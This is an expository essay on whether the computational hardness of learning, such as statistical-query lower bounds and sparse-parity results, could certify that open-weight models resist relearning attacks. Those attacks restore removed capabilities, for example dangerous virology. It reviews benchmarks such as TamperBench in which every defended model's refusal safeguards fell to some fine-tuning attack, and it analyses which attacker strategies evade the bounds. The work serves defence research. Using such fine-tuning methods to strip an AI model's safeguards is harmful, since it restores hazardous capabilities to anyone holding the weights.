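# Can the computational hardness of learning make neural networks tamper-resistant?

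## Removed capabilities and the case for resting a safeguard on hardness

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) anyone can download, run and change. A developer who publishes the weights gives up most of the controls that a company has over a model on its own servers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off any filter that comes with the weights, and that nobody can monitor or recall the copies. When OpenAI found in 2025 that an update had made its closed model GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, it restored the previous version. It cannot roll back the downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

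So a lasting safeguard has to be built into the weights, and users can change the weights by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on data the user chooses. Each training step takes a small batch of examples, computes which direction to move each parameter to reduce the model's error on them (the gradient), and moves the parameters slightly in that direction.

Much safety training teaches a model to refuse, but the model still has the underlying ability, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal. Capability removal is more ambitious and covers any step meant to leave the model without the ability. One way is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after dropping the 8 to 10 percent of documents that contained two or more terms from a list drawn from dual-use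 biology. The other way is unlearning, where the developer starts from a model that has the ability and adjusts the weights until it does badly on a chosen set of examples, the forget set.

A relearning attack is fine-tuning that restores a removed capability, and it can work without any of the data that was unlearned (the forget set). In an experiment on image classifiers, *From Dormant to Deleted* reports that accuracy on the forget set rose from around 50% after unlearning to nearly 100% after fine-tuning only on the rest of the training data. A model retrained from scratch without the forget set, which the paper treats as the gold standard of removal, stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning.

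Nobody expects to make relearning impossible. With enough data and enough steps an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model, as Casper and colleagues concede, and defenders can only hope to make the job "sufficiently onerous". That is what tamper resistance means here: undoing the safeguard by changing the weights costs the attacker a great deal. Tamper-resistant training pursues this property directly. In TAR, the method of Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the defender simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks make little headway. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, state the general aim as an optimization problem: the defender gets a single intervention, before release, and chooses it to maximize the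 number of training steps that the attacker will need. The model also has to stay useful, a condition that Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, build into their definition of tamper resistance. (Without it a developer could publish random numbers and claim success.)

### Recovery time and certificates

To say how much an attack costs, one has to say which attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, start from an attack protocol $A$, which fixes the parameters that the attacker trains, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), the step sizes and the random sampling of data. Write $\theta$ for the released weights, $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps of the attack, and $L$ for the average loss, a measure of error, on the attacker's dataset. The recovery time is the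 first step at which the expected loss reaches a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \inf\{t : \mathbb{E}_A[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\},$$

and it is infinite if the loss never gets there. An attacker will pick the best protocol available, so for a whole family of attacks $\mathfrak{A}$ the relevant number is the smallest recovery time in the family. A certificate is a lower bound on that number:

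$$B \le \inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A).$$

This means every attack in the named family needs at least $B$ steps. The developer computes $B$ from some property of the released weights, and the bound must hold for every release in a stated class.

This definition involves several choices, including how to measure success. The formula uses the loss on the attacker's own dataset, which a large network can reduce by memorizing the examples. If the question is whether a *capability* has come back, the loss should be measured on fresh inputs. An attack that wrecks the rest of the model is also of little use, so Rosati and colleagues count only attacks that reduce the model's general usefulness by no more than a fixed tolerance.

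The formula counts updates, so any work the attacker does on the weights before the first update must be counted separately. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning updates may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A certificate also gives no guarantee against attacks outside the family it covers. In their paper on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or to distill an existing one by training a new model on its outputs.

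Experiments bound the same quantity, recovery time, from above. If an attack succeeds in 300 steps, recovery time is at most 300 steps for every family of attacks that includes it. A failure after 5,000 steps applies only to the attack that was run, and doesn't rule out success within that time at a different learning rate.

### Why hardness is attractive

Developers of tamper-resistant models have so far had to rely on failed attacks as evidence. The preprint version of the TAR paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), reports tests against 28 adversaries and resistance to fine-tuning of up to 5,000 steps. This was a serious effort by the field's standards, but the defenders still chose the adversaries. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while outside tests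 find that state-of-the-art defences resist only several hundred steps.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, searching over 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. Five of the models had published defences, including TAR. Every model fell to at least one attack that lowered its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. The safeguard being attacked was refusal, so the result does not apply directly to removed capabilities. Testing removed capabilities this way has the same weakness, though, because the failure of any number of attacks does not limit how well the next one can do. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues wrote that no existing method of resisting training had theoretical guarantees.

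Cryptographers had the same trouble with ciphers, and they now prove reductions instead of arguing from lists of attacks. A reduction is a procedure that turns any successful attack on the scheme into an efficient solution to a particular mathematical problem. If many people have worked on that problem for decades without finding an efficient solution, this is evidence against every attack, including those nobody has thought of. The argument assumes that the problem is hard, and it covers only attackers with limited computing power.

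*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) uses computational hardness to defend machine learning models against adversarially altered inputs, on the assumption that the adversary's computation is bounded. The construction modifies a natural learning problem, and the paper leaves open whether something similar could work for an unmodified task such as image classification.

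For relearning, the natural place to look for a hard problem is learning itself. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave the subject its computational form. A learning problem has five parts:

- a set of inputs, for instance all strings of $n$ bits;
- an unknown target function $f$, which assigns an answer to each input;
- a concept class $C$, the set of functions from which the target comes;
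- a distribution $D$, from which random inputs arrive, each with its answer;
- a learner, an algorithm that reads these examples and outputs a guess $h$.

The learner succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its guess is wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of fresh inputs from $D$. Here $\epsilon$ is an error rate, whereas above it was a level of loss. The definition in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* requires one efficient algorithm that succeeds on every target in the class and under every distribution. A class is hard to learn when no algorithm of a stated kind succeeds within a stated budget. No single fixed function is hard to learn in this sense, because some algorithm has that function built in and outputs it without using the data.

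Learning has two costs, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *The Runtime of Learning*, keep apart: the number of examples and the amount of computation. They can differ wildly. Take a class with one function for each key of 100 bits, so $2^{100}$ functions in all. A standard calculation says that

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|C| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

examples are enough to make every function in the class that fits all of them a good guess. With $\epsilon = \delta = 0.01$ this comes to about 7,400 examples, which would fit in a small file. Finding a function that fits is another matter. A machine that tried a trillion keys per second would need about 40 billion years to go through them all. For some classes a cleverer method finds the key almost at once, and for others nobody knows one. Blum, in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*,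 gives a striking case of the gap. Two standard models of learning agree about which classes of functions on bit strings are learnable as long as computation is free. If one-way functions exist (functions that are quick to compute and infeasible to invert), the models come apart once the learner has to be efficient.

Lecture notes from the University of Oxford give an example of how a reduction works for learning. Let $N$ be the product of two large primes, chosen so that cubing modulo $N$ is reversible, and let the target function take a number $z$ to its cube root modulo $N$. Anyone who knows the two primes can compute this function quickly. The learner knows only $N$ and receives examples, each pairing a number with its cube root. But anyone who knows $N$ can produce such pairs by choosing a random number $y$, cubing it, and writing down $(y^3 \bmod N,\ y)$, so the learner could have generated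 the examples itself. If it could efficiently learn to answer correctly on fresh inputs, it would provide an efficient way to take cube roots modulo $N$ without the primes, which cryptographers usually assume is impossible. This holds whether the learner's guess at the function is a formula, a program or a neural network, as long as it runs efficiently.

### The argument in six premises

Fine-tuning is a learning algorithm, and a relearning attack can be read as a learning problem. The inputs are prompts, the target is the function from prompts to hazardous answers, and the examples are the attacker's data. If the target came from a class that is hard to learn, the theorem would supply the certificate that tests cannot. Written out with everything it takes for granted, the argument has six premises:

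1. Some functions are cheap to run and expensive to learn. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* sums up the basic result: if a one-way function exists, not everything that a small circuit computes is efficiently learnable. As *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) recounts, Valiant had already seen in 1984 that such limits follow from cryptographic assumptions. The usual candidates are parities, which report whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the input bits is odd, and pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can tell from random ones without the key.

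2. The attacker's algorithm is one that the theorem covers. Some lower bounds apply to every efficient algorithm, given a cryptographic assumption. Others need no assumption and apply only to algorithms that learn from approximate averages over the data, known as statistical queries. The attacker is free to use gradient descent or anything else.

3. The removed capability behaves like such a function. The theorems concern precisely defined classes, mostly of functions on strings of bits. A capability that a developer wants to remove is something like competent help with dangerous virology. The premise is that nobody can acquire this competence without, somewhere along the way, learning a function from a hard class.

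4. The released weights give no head start. The textbook learner begins with the concept class and the examples. An attacker begins with a trained model, and the premise is that nothing in its weights makes the capability cheaper to learn than it would be from a random initialization.

5. The attacker's data are those that the theorem assumes. Usually that means random inputs with their final answers, sometimes with a share of the answers wrong. The premise excludes better material, such as inputs that the attacker has picked for the purpose or examples that show the steps of a computation as well as its result.

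6. The resulting cost exceeds that of the attacker's cheapest other route. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) and attacked it with 305 million, so a defence that forced an attacker to run more than about 1,800 times that much fine-tuning would make it cheaper to train a model of the same size from scratch on unfiltered text.

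## Statistical-query lower bounds and what they say about gradient descent

In each fine-tuning step, an example affects the weights only through the gradient averaged over its batch. If every relearning attack amounted to learning from approximate averages, statistical-query lower bounds would apply to all such attacks, and the second premise would hold without any cryptographic assumption.

### Learning from approximate averages

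Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, introduced the model in order to characterize learning algorithms that still work when some labels are wrong. The learner in this model never receives an example. It submits a statistical query, which consists of a function $q(x,y)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$ and a tolerance $t$, and gets back some number $r$ with

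$$\left| r - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[q(x,f(x))\big] \right| \le t .$$

Any number in this range is a valid reply, and the proof of a lower bound may use the least helpful one. The bounds count only queries, so the learner can do unlimited computation between them.

A query might be the function that equals 1 when the third input bit and the answer are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The reply is how often both are 1, to within $t$. Anyone with examples can answer a query by averaging the function over them. The number of examples needed grows as $1/t^2$ (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*), so a tolerance of 0.001 requires on the order of a million.

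A learner that uses averages can correct for randomly flipped labels. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ and each flips with probability $\eta$, the average of the label times any function of the input is multiplied by $1-2\eta$, and a learner that knows $\eta$ can divide that factor out. Kearns proved that every class learnable from statistical queries is also learnable from examples with labels flipped in this way. Practically every class known to be efficiently learnable turned out to be learnable from statistical queries too, with the notable exception of parities.

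### The lower bound for parities

Write each input bit as a sign, with $x_i = -1$ for a one and $x_i = +1$ for a zero. The parity on a subset $S$ of the $n$ positions is

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i\in S} x_i ,$$

which is $-1$ exactly when the number of ones in $S$ is odd. Draw the inputs uniformly and pick a hidden subset $H$ at random from the $2^n$ possible ones. The learner knows everything except $H$.

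Any two different parities are uncorrelated. In the product $\chi_S\chi_{S'}$, the bits that both subsets contain cancel because $x_i^2 = 1$, leaving the parity of the bits that belong to only one subset. For example, if $S=\{1,2\}$ and $S'=\{1,2,3\}$, the product is $x_3$, which is $+1$ and $-1$ equally often. Two different subsets always leave at least one such random bit, so the product averages to zero.

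Now take an arbitrary query. Since the label $y$ has only two values, the query splits into a part without the label and a part that the label multiplies:

$$q(x,y) = a(x) + y\,g(x), \qquad g(x) = \tfrac12\big(q(x,1) - q(x,-1)\big).$$

The learner can work out the average of $a(x)$ without any help, because it knows how the inputs are distributed. Everything the query can reveal about $H$ is in the average of $\chi_H(x)\,g(x)$, the correlation between $g$ and the hidden parity. (Zhao's short proof treats only queries of the form $y\,g(x)$. With two-valued labels and a known input distribution, the split extends it to all of them.)

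The parities also form a complete set of coordinates. Every function on $n$ bits is a sum $g = \sum_S c_S\,\chi_S$, where $c_S$ is the correlation of $g$ with $\chi_S$. Parseval's identity, which is Pythagoras's theorem for these coordinates, gives

$$\sum_S c_S^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[g(x)^2\big] \le 1 .$$

So at most $1/t^2$ subsets can have a correlation larger than $t$ with $g$, or the sum would exceed 1. For every other choice of $H$, the true correlation is within tolerance of zero, so the learner may get zero as its reply.

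While the replies are all "no correlation", the learner could have predicted them, so its queries might as well have been fixed in advance. After $k$ of them it has tested at most $k/t^2$ subsets. The chance that a random $H$ is among those is at most $k/(t^2 2^n)$, and a learner that wants a good chance of success needs about

$$2^n\,t^2$$

queries. If it never gets an informative reply, its final guess is independent of $H$. By Parseval again, such a guess has a squared correlation of only $2^{-n}$ with the hidden parity on average, so it predicts labels about as well as a coin.

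For $n = 100$ and $t = 0.001$, there are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ subsets and each query can test a million of them, so the learner needs about $10^{24}$ queries. At a trillion queries per second, this would take about 40,000 years.

A finer tolerance doesn't help the learner. At $t = 2^{-50}$ the lower bound on the number of queries drops to one, but answering that query by averaging takes about $2^{100}$ examples. If every query gets fresh examples, the total is around $2^n$ examples at any tolerance.

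### SQ dimension

Blum, Furst, Jackson, Kearns, Mansour and Rudich extended the argument beyond parities in 1994. The SQ dimension of a concept class under a distribution $D$ is now commonly defined as the largest number $d$ such that the class contains $d$ functions whose pairwise correlations are at most $1/d$ in absolute value. Learning the class with tolerance $t$ takes on the order of $d\,t^2$ queries.

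A rough converse also holds. Suppose the class contains at most $d$ nearly uncorrelated functions, and take a largest such set. Every target in the class must have a correlation of about $1/d$ or more with some member of the set, since otherwise we could add the target to it. A learner can therefore test the members one by one and find a function that predicts the target slightly better than chance, in at most $d$ queries. So the SQ dimension roughly determines how hard it is to do better than chance using only averages.

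The dimension is $2^n$ for all parities on $n$ bits, but only about $\binom{n}{k}$ for parities on exactly $k$ of them, which is much smaller when $k$ is small. With $n = 100$ and $k = 3$ there are 161,700 candidates, fewer than a single query of tolerance 0.001 can rule out, so the bound is trivial. With $k = 10$ there are about 17 trillion candidates and the bound is 17 million queries, far below the $10^{24}$ for all parities. A large computer could make that many queries.

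Some classes of small neural networks with real-valued inputs are also hard to learn. Zhao describes a network with a single hidden layer that has one hidden unit for each of the 1,024 patterns of signs on 10 inputs chosen from 100. The network adds up the units' outputs with weights $+1$ or $-1$ according to the parity of the pattern, so changing the sign of one chosen input changes the sign of the output. When the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, two networks built on different choices are therefore uncorrelated, and there are again about 17 trillion choices. The resulting lower bound is slightly weaker than the one for parities. It applies to queries that correlate the label with a function of the input, but a learner with real-valued labels could also ask for other statistics, such as the average of $y^2 g(x)$.

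### A gradient is a list of queries

Suppose a model $h_\theta$ trains on squared error over the whole distribution. The slope of the loss in the direction of parameter $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_j}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h_\theta(x)-y)^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[h_\theta(x)\,\frac{\partial h_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[y\,\frac{\partial h_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\right].$$

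The first term involves only the inputs. The second is a correlation between the label and a function the learner can compute, so it is a statistical query (after scaling, if the function takes values beyond 1). *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the standard model of full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses all the data, and applies Kearns's theorem on parities to it directly.

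A run of $T$ steps on a model with $p$ parameters makes $Tp$ queries, or about $3.5\times10^{13}$ for 5,000 steps on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. If the gradients were accurate only to within 0.001, the chance that such a run learns anything about a random 100-bit parity would be below 1 in 30 billion.

The gradient depends only very weakly on the hidden subset. By Parseval, the correlation between $\partial h_\theta/\partial\theta_j$ and a random parity has a typical size of at most $2^{-n/2}$, about $10^{-15}$ for $n = 100$. Exact arithmetic would preserve this correlation, but the computer adds it to a first term of ordinary size, and 32-bit numbers near 1 are accurate only to about $10^{-7}$, so rounding erases it.

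Even a very small amount of random noise has the same effect. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, proved that gradient descent on a network of polynomial size fails to learn random parities when the gradients contain exponentially small Gaussian noise. If the labels contained that little noise instead, they would be effectively clean, and a learner with access to the examples could still solve the problem.

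The strength of the guarantee depends on the details of the proof. Zhao shows that a statistical-query learner can imitate noisy gradient descent if its tolerance is about $\delta s/(T\sqrt{p})$, where $s$ is the size of the noise and $\delta$ is the probability that the imitation fails. Ignoring constants, $s = \delta = 0.01$ with the model and 5,000 steps from above gives a tolerance of roughly $2\times10^{-13}$. At that tolerance, the lower bound rules out nothing until the parity has about 130 input bits. "Exponentially hard" describes how difficulty grows with input size, so a developer would have to check that the bound rules something out at the size they need.

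Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, which can express parities and be analyzed exactly. The difficulty they found in training on such targets was flatness around saddle points rather than bad local minima. Every local minimum with the smallest possible norm is a global minimum, even for hard targets. But for a parity on $n$ bits there are saddle points of order at least $n/2$, so for 100 bits the loss near them falls no faster than roughly the 50th power of the distance moved.

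### Batch size and rounding

Attackers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small random batch instead of the whole distribution. A small batch contains information about individual examples that an average over the distribution would remove.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, put the batch size into the bound. For gradient descent with noise of size $\sigma$ and batches of $b$ examples, they showed that the error rate on a random target from the class is at least

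$$\frac12 - \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac1b + \mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here CP, the cross-predictability, is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. For parities, it is $2^{-n}$. $J$ is the total size of the gradient steps that the same network would take on random labels, so it doesn't depend on the target. With a batch of 100 million examples and a tiny CP, the last factor is 0.01 and the bound can be informative. With a batch of 32, the factor is 0.42 and the bound is uninformative unless $J$ is at most slightly larger than $\sigma$.

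A year later Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, located the boundary almost exactly. In their model the computer clips each coordinate of each example's gradient to the range from $-1$ to $1$, averages over the batch, and rounds the result to a multiple of $\rho$, the precision. Two conditions matter:

- If $b\rho^2 > C\log(Tp/\delta)$ for a certain constant $C$, SGD can do no more than a statistical-query learner, up to an extra error of $\delta$.
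- If $b\rho < 1/8$, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any learner that works from examples, again up to a small extra error.

The average gradient over a batch of $b$ examples differs from the true average by about $1/\sqrt b$. When the precision is much coarser than that, rounding hides the difference, and the rounded gradient is a valid answer to a statistical query. A single example moves the batch average by about $1/b$, so when the precision is finer than that, each example has a detectable effect on the rounded gradient. Nobody knows how powerful SGD is between these two conditions.

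The table gives the thresholds for 5,000 steps on 6.9 billion parameters, with $\delta = 0.01$. The theorem does not specify $C$, so the last column uses $C = 1$.

| Precision $\rho$ | SGD can imitate any sample-based learner | SGD stays within statistical queries |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-8}$ | batches under 32 | batches over about 2.3 million |
| $2^{-16}$ | batches under 8,192 | batches over about $1.5\times10^{11}$ |
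| $2^{-24}$ | batches under about 2.1 million | batches over about $10^{16}$ |

The match with real hardware is loose, because floating-point formats round relative to the size of each number. Still, fine-tuning batches usually hold tens to thousands of examples. At the coarsest precision, most of these batches fall in the gap where nothing is proved, and at finer precisions they fall where imitation is possible. The theorem doesn't confine the attacker to statistical queries in either case.

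It doesn't help the defender either if the attacker reuses a fixed dataset. For full-batch training on $m$ examples, Abbe and colleagues proved that imitation works when $\rho < 1/(8m)$, so 17 bits of precision are enough for 10,000 examples. Their guarantee in the other direction needs $m$ to exceed roughly $Tp\log(1/\rho)/\rho^2$, which is about $10^{19}$ examples for the same model and number of steps with $\rho = 2^{-8}$. Full-batch gradient descent is commonly described as a statistical-query algorithm, which is correct when the gradient is averaged over the whole distribution but depends on the rounding when the dataset is finite.

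Some papers prove lower bounds for small batches by restricting the gradients further. For example, *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) analyses a version of SGD that updates one coordinate at a time and keeps only a few bits of each example's gradient. An attacker has no reason to accept such restrictions.

### Networks built to imitate other algorithms

The imitation proof starts by showing how to recover one complete example from batch averages. If a query takes only the values 0 and 1, its average over $b$ examples is a multiple of $1/b$, so a learner that knows the average to better than $1/(2b)$ can round it to get the exact count. The learner uses these counts to build an example bit by bit. It asks how many examples in the batch begin with a given string of bits, and how many of those continue with a 1. If several match, it extends the string by a 0 or a 1, with probabilities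 proportional to the counts, and continues with a new batch. If exactly one matches, the same counts show all its remaining bits. The learner gets one genuine random example after a number of queries that is, on average, proportional to the example's length. It can repeat this to collect as many examples as it wants, then run any algorithm on them.

To turn this into SGD, Abbe and colleagues design a network in which one gradient step stores the reply to one query. For example, the model $1 - \langle \Phi(x), w\rangle$ with all weights $w$ at zero predicts 1 for every input, so it makes errors only on examples with label 0. The gradient is therefore minus the average of $\Phi(x)$ over the batch, with all other examples counted as zero, and after one step $w$ equals that average. The full construction chains many such pieces together, with a kind of clock that tracks the step and subnetworks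 that compute the next query from the earlier replies.

Abbe and Sandon had already proved the case of one example per step in 2020. If some algorithm learns a class from examples in polynomial time, then a network of polynomial size learns it by SGD in polynomially many steps, even with moderate noise in the gradients. The starting weights do not depend on the target. SGD can therefore learn parities efficiently, which no statistical-query learner can do.

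This hardly helps someone who wants to restore a removed capability. It requires what Abbe and colleagues call a "very carefully constructed network", with starting weights that look nothing like those of a trained language model. Building that network requires an efficient algorithm for the learning problem, and an attacker who already had one would simply run it. Abbe and Sandon remark that in practice there may be no obvious reason to replace a general learning algorithm with its SGD imitation.

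Because SGD can imitate every efficient learner, a defender who proved that no SGD attack succeeds, whatever the network and starting weights, would also have proved that no efficient algorithm succeeds. Zhao points out that an unconditional proof of this kind would settle major open problems in complexity theory. A certificate against SGD therefore has to restrict which networks and starting weights it covers, or rely on an assumption.

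### Bounds for ordinary training

Barzilai and Shamir (2026) took the first of these routes in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proving a lower bound for plain SGD with one example per step and no added noise or rounding. The target is $\sin(u\cdot x)$, a continuous relative of parity, where $x$ has $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates and $u$ is a hidden vector of length $\sqrt d$. The learner is a two-layer network with random starting weights and a learning rate of at most $1/d$. With high probability, its loss stays exponentially close to its initial value for at least $\exp(d^{1/3})$ steps.

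In the proof, the useful part of each gradient is so small compared with the noise from using a single example that the weights drift almost like a random walk. A random walk in many dimensions is very unlikely to line up with a particular direction $u$. Until the weights line up with $u$, the gradient stays uninformative, so the drift continues.

This theorem is closer to what a defender needs than any of the statistical-query bounds, because it applies to an algorithm that people use. It still falls far short. For $d = 1{,}000$ the formula gives about 22,000 steps and for $d = 8{,}000$ about 480 million, though the theorem applies only above some unspecified dimension. The network is shallow, and its weights start out random, with no information about $u$. An attacker starts from a trained model, so even a much stronger version of the theorem would leave the fourth premise unproven.

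Barzilai and Shamir also collect cases where statistical-query bounds are wrong for gradient methods. In all of them the bound overstates how hard learning is, which should worry a defender. Their simplest example is the class of functions that copy one of $d$ input bits. A learner that can ask for a whole vector of averages at once, with the tolerance $t$ measured as Euclidean distance, needs at least $\tfrac12 t^2 d$ queries, which is 5,000 for a million bits and a tolerance of 0.1. Yet SGD on a simple two-layer network finds the right bit in a number of steps that grows only as $\log d$, and the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. The two differ because the statistical-query bound allows for the worst possible errors in the averages, whereas the errors from random examples are spread evenly over all the coordinates and have little effect. A recovery time estimated from such a bound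 can therefore be exponentially too long.

The prediction holds in practice for parities. Barzilai and Shamir describe strong empirical evidence that parities are hard to learn for standard networks trained with SGD, and the only known exceptions are the synthetic networks of the imitation proofs. Their own proof requires a certain quantity to stay bounded, and they note that it goes to infinity for those networks. It is an open question whether this happens only for artificial constructions.

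All these bounds concern a target drawn at random from a class. No fixed function is hard to learn in that sense because, as Abbe and Sandon observed in 2018, one could start with a network that already correlates with it. A developer who removes a specific capability has a fixed target in mind.

The attacker also has the individual examples, so does not have to learn from averages. Gradient descent is the most convenient method for most tasks, and an attacker who makes no progress with it can try another. The bound for a random 100-bit parity is $10^{24}$ queries, but Gaussian elimination finds the hidden subset from a few hundred clean examples in well under a second.

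## Parities: hard for gradient descent, easy for some other algorithms

A parity on four bits labels an input 1 if it has an odd number of 1s and 0 if it has an even number. The input 1011 has label 1, and 0110 has label 0. If a learner sees only the first three bits of an input, say 101, the whole input could be 1010, with label 0, or 1011, with label 1. Whatever the first three bits are, flipping the fourth changes the label. So if the fourth bit is a fair coin flip, the label is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 after the learner has seen the other three.

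A learner that sees every bit but doesn't know which ones determine the label has the same trouble, because any two different parities are uncorrelated. The parity of the first three bits matches the label on 8 of the 16 inputs, and so does the first bit alone. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the accuracy of a guess therefore gives no feedback until the guessed subset is exactly right.

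For many other functions, a partly right guess predicts the label better than chance. If the label is the majority of five bits, for example, the majority of just three of them matches it on 26 of the 32 possible inputs. A learner can therefore start with a crude guess and improve it gradually, as gradient descent needs to do.

A sparse parity depends on only $k$ of the $n$ input bits, so there are $\binom{n}{k}$ candidate subsets. For $n = 1000$, this is about $1.7\times10^8$ when $k = 3$ and about $2.6\times10^{23}$ when $k = 10$. A machine that tests a trillion candidates per second would finish in a fraction of a millisecond for $k = 3$ but would need over 8,000 years for $k = 10$. Even for $k = 10$, 100 clean examples almost certainly rule out every subset except the true one, so data is not the bottleneck.

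### Training networks on sparse parities

Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with a fresh batch of random examples at each step. They used 15 architectures, mostly small two-layer networks and single neurons with unusual activation functions, and varied the batch size (from 1 to 1,024), the loss function and the distribution of the starting weights. For every combination, there was at least one learning rate, out of four, at which at least a fifth of the 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

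For most of a run, the error usually stayed near 50%, and then it dropped abruptly. The weights were moving steadily in the right direction long before the error changed. A random search could produce the same abrupt drop, but it would also sometimes succeed at the start, which happened in none of a million runs.

A single neuron shows how this is possible. The bits and the label are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the neuron's weights all start at 1, so it initially outputs the sum of the bits if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Up to sign, the gradient for weight $i$ is the average of the label times $x_i$, counting only examples where the sum is positive. If bit $i$ is relevant, multiplying by $x_i$ removes it from the label and leaves a parity on $k-1$ bits; otherwise the product is a parity on $k+1$ bits. Whether the sum is positive is a majority vote of the bits, which for even $k$ correlates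 slightly more with the smaller parity, so the relevant weights get slightly larger gradients.

The difference is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so distinguishing it from sampling noise takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples. Ignoring constants, this is 27,000 examples for 4 relevant bits out of 30, and $10^{27}$ for 10 out of 1,000. Training time in the experiments also grew roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent that depended on $k$, but it grew faster than that for larger inputs.

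A variant of gradient descent matches the statistical-query lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) used sign SGD, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction given by the gradient and ignores gradients below a threshold. Their two-layer network has a number of hidden units exponential in $k$ but independent of $n$. They proved that it finds the subset from about $n^{k-1}$ examples, in a number of steps that grows only as $\log n$. Each example is used to answer about $n$ queries per hidden unit, so the total is about $n^k$ queries. The theorem of Barak and colleagues required about $n^{k+1}$ examples. For 3 relevant bits out of 1,000, that is $10^{12}$ examples rather than $10^6$.

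(The design assumes that the attacker knows $k$, because each hidden unit raises its input to the $k$-th power. An attacker who doesn't know it can try 2, then 3, and so on.)

This means nobody will ever prove a much stronger lower bound for learning sparse parities that applies to gradient methods in general, so a defender can't rely on one. With three relevant bits out of 1,000, learning the parity takes about a billion queries, which requires little compute.

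An attacker can also choose which resource to spend. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, put four of them into one bound. Let a network with $r$ parameters train for $T$ steps, with gradients accurate to within $\tau$. If

$$\frac{rT}{\tau^2\delta} \le \frac12\binom{n}{k},$$

then for some parity on $k$ bits, training remains entirely independent of the target with probability at least $1-\delta$. Since about $1/\tau^2$ examples give a gradient of accuracy $\tau$, the left side is roughly parameters times steps times examples, divided by the chance of success. As in the statistical-query model, the proof lets an adversary choose the errors in the gradient.

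For 10 relevant bits out of 1,000, the right side is $1.3\times10^{23}$. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps contributes $3.5\times10^{13}$, so an even chance of success requires about 2 billion examples. For 3 relevant bits, the right side is 83 million, which is less than the number of parameters, so the bound rules out nothing even after a single step.

Edelman and colleagues also proved that wider networks can learn from less data. In their construction, each hidden unit starts with connections to only $s$ of the input bits. When $s$ is smaller than $k$, about $(n/k)^s$ units and $(n/k)^{k-s-1}$ examples are enough to identify the relevant bits in a constant number of steps. With $n = 1000$ and $k = 10$, choosing $s = 2$ gives $10^4$ units and $10^{14}$ examples, while $s = 5$ gives $10^{10}$ units and $10^8$ examples, so the product is $10^{18}$ in both cases. A wider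 network is more likely to have a unit that starts out connected to the right bits, so width acts as a parallel search. In their experiments, with 50 runs for each combination of width and dataset size, wider networks succeeded with less data.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, with a small transformer on parities of about half the input bits. Each run had 10,000 steps with batches of 256. With 8,000 examples, both architectures reliably learned parities on inputs of up to 16 bits. With ten times as many examples, the perceptron learned parities on inputs of up to 22 bits, but the transformer got worse. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on fresh 18-bit inputs.

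| Training examples | 10,000 steps | Steps proportional to examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.1% | 100% |
| 240,000 | – | 100% |
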